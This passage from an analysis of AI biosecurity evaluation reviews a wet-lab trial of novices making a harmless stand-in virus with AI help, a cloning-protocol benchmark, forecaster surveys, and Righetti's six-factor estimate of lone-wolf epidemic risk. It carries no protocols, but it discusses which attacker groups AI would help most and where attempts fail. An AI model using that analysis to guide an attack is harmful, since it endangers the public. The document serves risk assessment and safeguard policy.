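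As a rough estimate, if a perfect model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This would be a substantial gain on one task, but only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks unless AI had also helped more with that step.

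Newer models might come closer to this. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested made fewer of the 2025 models' mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions, which matters a great deal if the users are beginners. But models still can't reliably plan a complete cloning experiment. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of this skill, the best system tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27.0% of the tasks that involve developing a protocol. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of 50.

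The model's failures rarely came from a lack of basic knowledge. More often, its plan was nearly right but contained an error that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch. Hong and colleagues' explanation for the 2025 result may therefore still apply to current models on difficult tasks, since a novice with ten plans has no good way to tell which one works. But the benchmark's tasks are probably harder than the trial's simplified task, and a beginner with a 2026 model might do quite well on the simplified one.

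### Trials every six months

The trial's last session was on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. Righetti accepts in the METR post that a careful trial can't fit into the days or few weeks a company usually has between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, testing several models together, while companies continue to run written tests on every new model. The trials would show what the written scores mean in practice. In a period of rapid change, researchers could even run a trial continuously, adding new participants as new models came out.

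The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. This doesn't work if the company has let people download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because it can't take them back. Also, if each trial takes six months to write up, as this one did, its results will always describe models at least half a year old. Righetti expects later trials to be quicker to set up, because the team has learned a lot about how to run them.

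The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the costs of two benchmarks. By Righetti's figures, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, $2.9 million. Models also tend to beat a benchmark within months, and it then loses much of its value. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

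Righetti also writes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward, because most of the costs are fixed. That is true if participants can use whichever model they like, as they could here. But researchers would need a separate group for each model to find out whether one helps more than another, and this trial had too few successes to compare even two groups well. A repeat would need more people, more time or easier tasks to compare groups better. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still predicting what a trial of newer models could find.

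Righetti wants companies to start building safeguards without waiting for such a study. Existing safety filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started only after a trial had found danger would have to delay its model or rely on filters it had hardly tested. If it starts early, it can find out where the filters fail and where they get in the way of legitimate science. Righetti therefore separates the decision to start developing safeguards from the decision that they must now work reliably, and expects trials to inform mainly the second.

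For a trial to serve as a warning, companies would have to decide beforehand what result should count as one. Hong and colleagues note that specialists don't agree on how much help to novices is enough to matter. In this trial, about 6 or 7 in 100 beginners succeeded without AI. How far above that baseline the rate would have to rise before it became dangerous depends on how many people would attempt an attack and what else could stop them.

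## Expert forecasts and Righetti's estimate of the risk

Righetti relies on the judgement of experts and superforecasters where tests and trials can't provide a number, and the 2025 report shows the spread of their estimates as well as the averages. Forecasters recorded their predictions for the laboratory trial before the results were in, a practice Righetti recommends in the post for METR. Without that record, people could easily have said afterwards that beginners were always going to fail.

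### Two surveys of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran two surveys. In one, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 abilities that AI might gain, and for several of these abilities the median rose to 1.5%. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

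Taken literally, these answers imply a 1.5% risk for 2028, since AI has already met the condition. But when the institute asked a different group about a very similar event later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%. Some people in this group may not have known about o3's result. Or forecasters who imagine an AI passing a hard test may also imagine it doing many other things well. Either way, the 1.5% is weak evidence about the risk from models that have merely passed the test.

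The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

In the later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many of the trial's participants would complete all three core tasks.

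| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how often beginners would succeed. But their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, close to the central estimate Hong and colleagues later got from their statistical model. The other groups were closer on the success rates but expected AI to roughly double them. With only 17 virologists, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, though when Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew samples from the answers, the groups ranked in the same order more than 75% of the time.

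Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The change is small compared with the disagreement in the first round, when the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

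After this surprising result, forecasters cut their estimates of what novices could do by much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. An outbreak could also come from a skilled attacker or a laboratory accident, and the question was about 2028, when models will be better. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These figures could easily be too low, given how badly the earlier group of forecasters underestimated AI's progress on written tests.

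### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti's 2025 report estimates the risk of a lone-wolf epidemic attack. It defines this as a deliberate release by one to five people, acting for no organisation or state, that causes more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the relevant education and enough money;
- what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory;
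- what share of those could also overcome the practical obstacles to a real attack;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely a release is to become an epidemic;
- how many people an epidemic would kill.

The evidence for these numbers varies widely in quality. Official statistics give a fair idea of how many people have degrees, and past pandemics are a guide to the number of deaths. The chance of laboratory success is less certain. An earlier study put it at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices, while answers to the survey by Williams and colleagues implied about 11% for people with doctorates in wet-lab biology and 1% for STEM graduates. Righetti chose 20% and 1%.

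These rates are low partly because most people give up. Righetti assumes that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would last a year. On the survey's figures, most successes among STEM graduates would come from the few who lasted a year. AI would therefore have to help people succeed within about three to six months to add many more successes.

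Intent is harder still to estimate. The few known cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and known plots against American presidents suggest about 0.1. The survey answers for biology PhDs were far higher, at 1 to 100 per million. Suspecting that some respondents had misread the question, Righetti treated the answers as an upper limit and chose 0.3 for PhDs. That may be right, but it makes the survey a weak check on the number people disagree about most. A rate of 1 per million for PhDs would raise the estimate of today's risk from about 0.17% to 0.45% a year.

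Righetti uses 20% as the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, based largely on private conversations with experts. The report leaves out much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. This is a sensible precaution, but readers can't check the number.

### Working through the estimate

The AI scenario assumes that AI gives substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, without added safeguards. The table multiplies the figures from Righetti's summary for each group. Where there are two numbers, the first is for today and the second is for the AI scenario.

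| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could carry out an attack | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | **0.12% → 0.24%** | **0.04% → 0.87%** | **0.01% → 0.26%** |

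Of the 150,000 PhDs today, 30,000 could make the virus and about 20,000 could also carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of those 20,000 try each year, there will be one capable attempt about every 170 years. One in five capable attempts would cause an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic from this group is 0.12% a year. The combined chance for all three groups is about 0.17% a year today and 1.4% in the AI scenario.

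In the published summary, the row with 67% and 33% has the wrong label. The label says these are the shares of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed section on operations gives similar figures as success rates. Today's total is about 0.17% on either reading, but in the AI scenario, taking the label literally gives 2.4%, far above Righetti's result. The figure for people without doctorates also varies, from 33% in the summary to 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the text. Using 26% gives totals of 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI, and using 50% gives 0.2% and 2.0%, so the choice matters less than the uncertainty about intent.

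Righetti's own totals come from 100,000 simulations, each of which draws every input at random from a range of plausible values. The median result is 0.15% a year today, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, and about 1.0% in the AI scenario, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 a year today to 14,000 in the AI scenario, where the range is 1,200 to 305,000. These death figures are averages over many years, almost all of them without an attack. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year.

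The medians probably understate the risk the model implies. Someone who is unsure whether the chance is 0.15% or 13% should act on the average of the possibilities, and a few very high values pull that average above the median. If the results are skewed in roughly the way Righetti assumes for most inputs, the averages would be about two to three times the medians.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave their own numbers. Their median for the AI scenario was 0.6% a year, up from 0.1% today but lower than Righetti's figure. Righetti had tried to recruit experts with differing views, and some of their ranges didn't overlap. But they had all read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards those figures, so their broad agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it looks.

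Righetti concludes that today's risk is well below other public health priorities, and that the AI scenario "demands action, but not overreaction". This means safeguards that target misuse and leave most scientific uses alone. The wide ranges in the estimates make it hard to be confident that stronger measures would be an overreaction. A 13% yearly chance of an epidemic would justify much more than the filters and screening that a 1% chance may call for.

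### The warning level and the trial

The AI scenario begins when models cross two capability thresholds, which are test results agreed in advance to signal that a model has become more dangerous. For laboratory work, a randomised trial would have to find that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. For planning, AI would have to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In RAND's 2023 exercise, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

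AI's help with planning seems to have no effect in the table, since 33% of capable STEM graduates could carry out an attack in both scenarios. Righetti explains that the few who can make a virus today are unusually able, so they would probably also be good at the other steps of an attack. AI would allow less able people to make a virus too, and its help with planning would roughly make up for their lower ability.

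Much of the increase comes from effects that neither test would measure. Righetti assumes that an AI able to help STEM graduates this much would also help PhDs and everyone else, and that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try once they knew it had become easier. If only the STEM graduates' laboratory success changed, the total would rise from 0.17% to about 0.6%, not 1.4%. The extra assumptions are plausible, but some reviewers thought raising the figures for intent was too speculative.

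Other forecasters would raise their estimates of the risk less in response to a trial result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, although that 20-point gain is twice the one in Righetti's threshold. The questions differ, since the survey also counted accidents, which AI might not affect, and Righetti's threshold involves a harder task and help with planning. Still, a sevenfold increase looks high compared with these estimates.

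The 2025 trial did not test the threshold directly. Its participants weren't all STEM graduates, they made a harmless stand-in virus from supplied DNA, and they didn't write attack plans. The study Righetti describes would give each group three months and $100,000, and require it to buy many of its own materials and complete the whole process. The comparison group could use AI models from 2023, so the study would measure the effect of newer AI, not of AI as a whole.

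Even so, the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models had crossed the laboratory threshold. At the top of Hong and colleagues' range, AI added about nine successes per 100 people, which is just short of the threshold's 10 percentage points, and the tasks were easier than those the threshold describes. This conclusion is uncertain mainly because participants had much less time than the threshold allows.

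### Novices or experts

In the worked example, PhDs account for about 70% of today's risk. In the AI scenario, they account for only 18%, STEM graduates for 63% and everyone else for 19%. This is mostly because there are so few PhDs. Even if AI enabled every one of them to make the virus, they would contribute 0.6% to the yearly risk, less than the 0.87% from STEM graduates. This supports Righetti's decision to concentrate on novices, who mostly can't make the virus today and so have the most to gain from AI.

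But the example assumes that an expert's attack would be no worse than a novice's. One reviewer thought molecular biologists with doctorates could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. At the lower figure, PhDs would account for about 95% of expected deaths even in the AI scenario. That may be too extreme, but it shows that the case for concentrating on novices is much stronger when counting epidemics than when counting deaths.

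Richard Moulange and Cassidy Nelson, biosecurity researchers whom Righetti thanks in the report, worry more about people who already have some expertise. The model has no separate group for them. A physicist and a laboratory technician with a biology degree both count as STEM graduates, though AI would probably help the technician much more. An average gain of 10 points could come from a gain of 50 points for a fifth of the graduates and none for the rest. If so, people with some expertise would account for the increase attributed to novices in the model, and a trial limited to beginners could miss it.

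In a post for METR, Righetti calls for researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams now, because finding a design that works will take several attempts. This seems right, especially since the evidence on experts so far comes mostly from desk work. Such trials could also test whether AI helps experts develop new threats. That kind of help affects deaths more than the number of attacks. When Righetti adds help with discovering dangerous viruses to the AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

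The report covers only lone wolves who try to start an epidemic. It leaves out states, organised groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti regards the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities.

Sceptics object that the threat itself is too speculative. Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found little to justify alarm. In one study, three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group. RAND's exercise, with 45 participants, had a comparison group and found no significant benefit. Peppin and colleagues also point out that access to biological knowledge is only one of the steps that lead to harm.

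Later studies have partly addressed the complaint about methods, but the larger point about the chain still stands, and Righetti's model is built around it. The disagreement is about how likely people are to get through the later stages, which more laboratory trials won't settle. Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to narrow the estimate of how many people would try, since they have records of plots that never became public.
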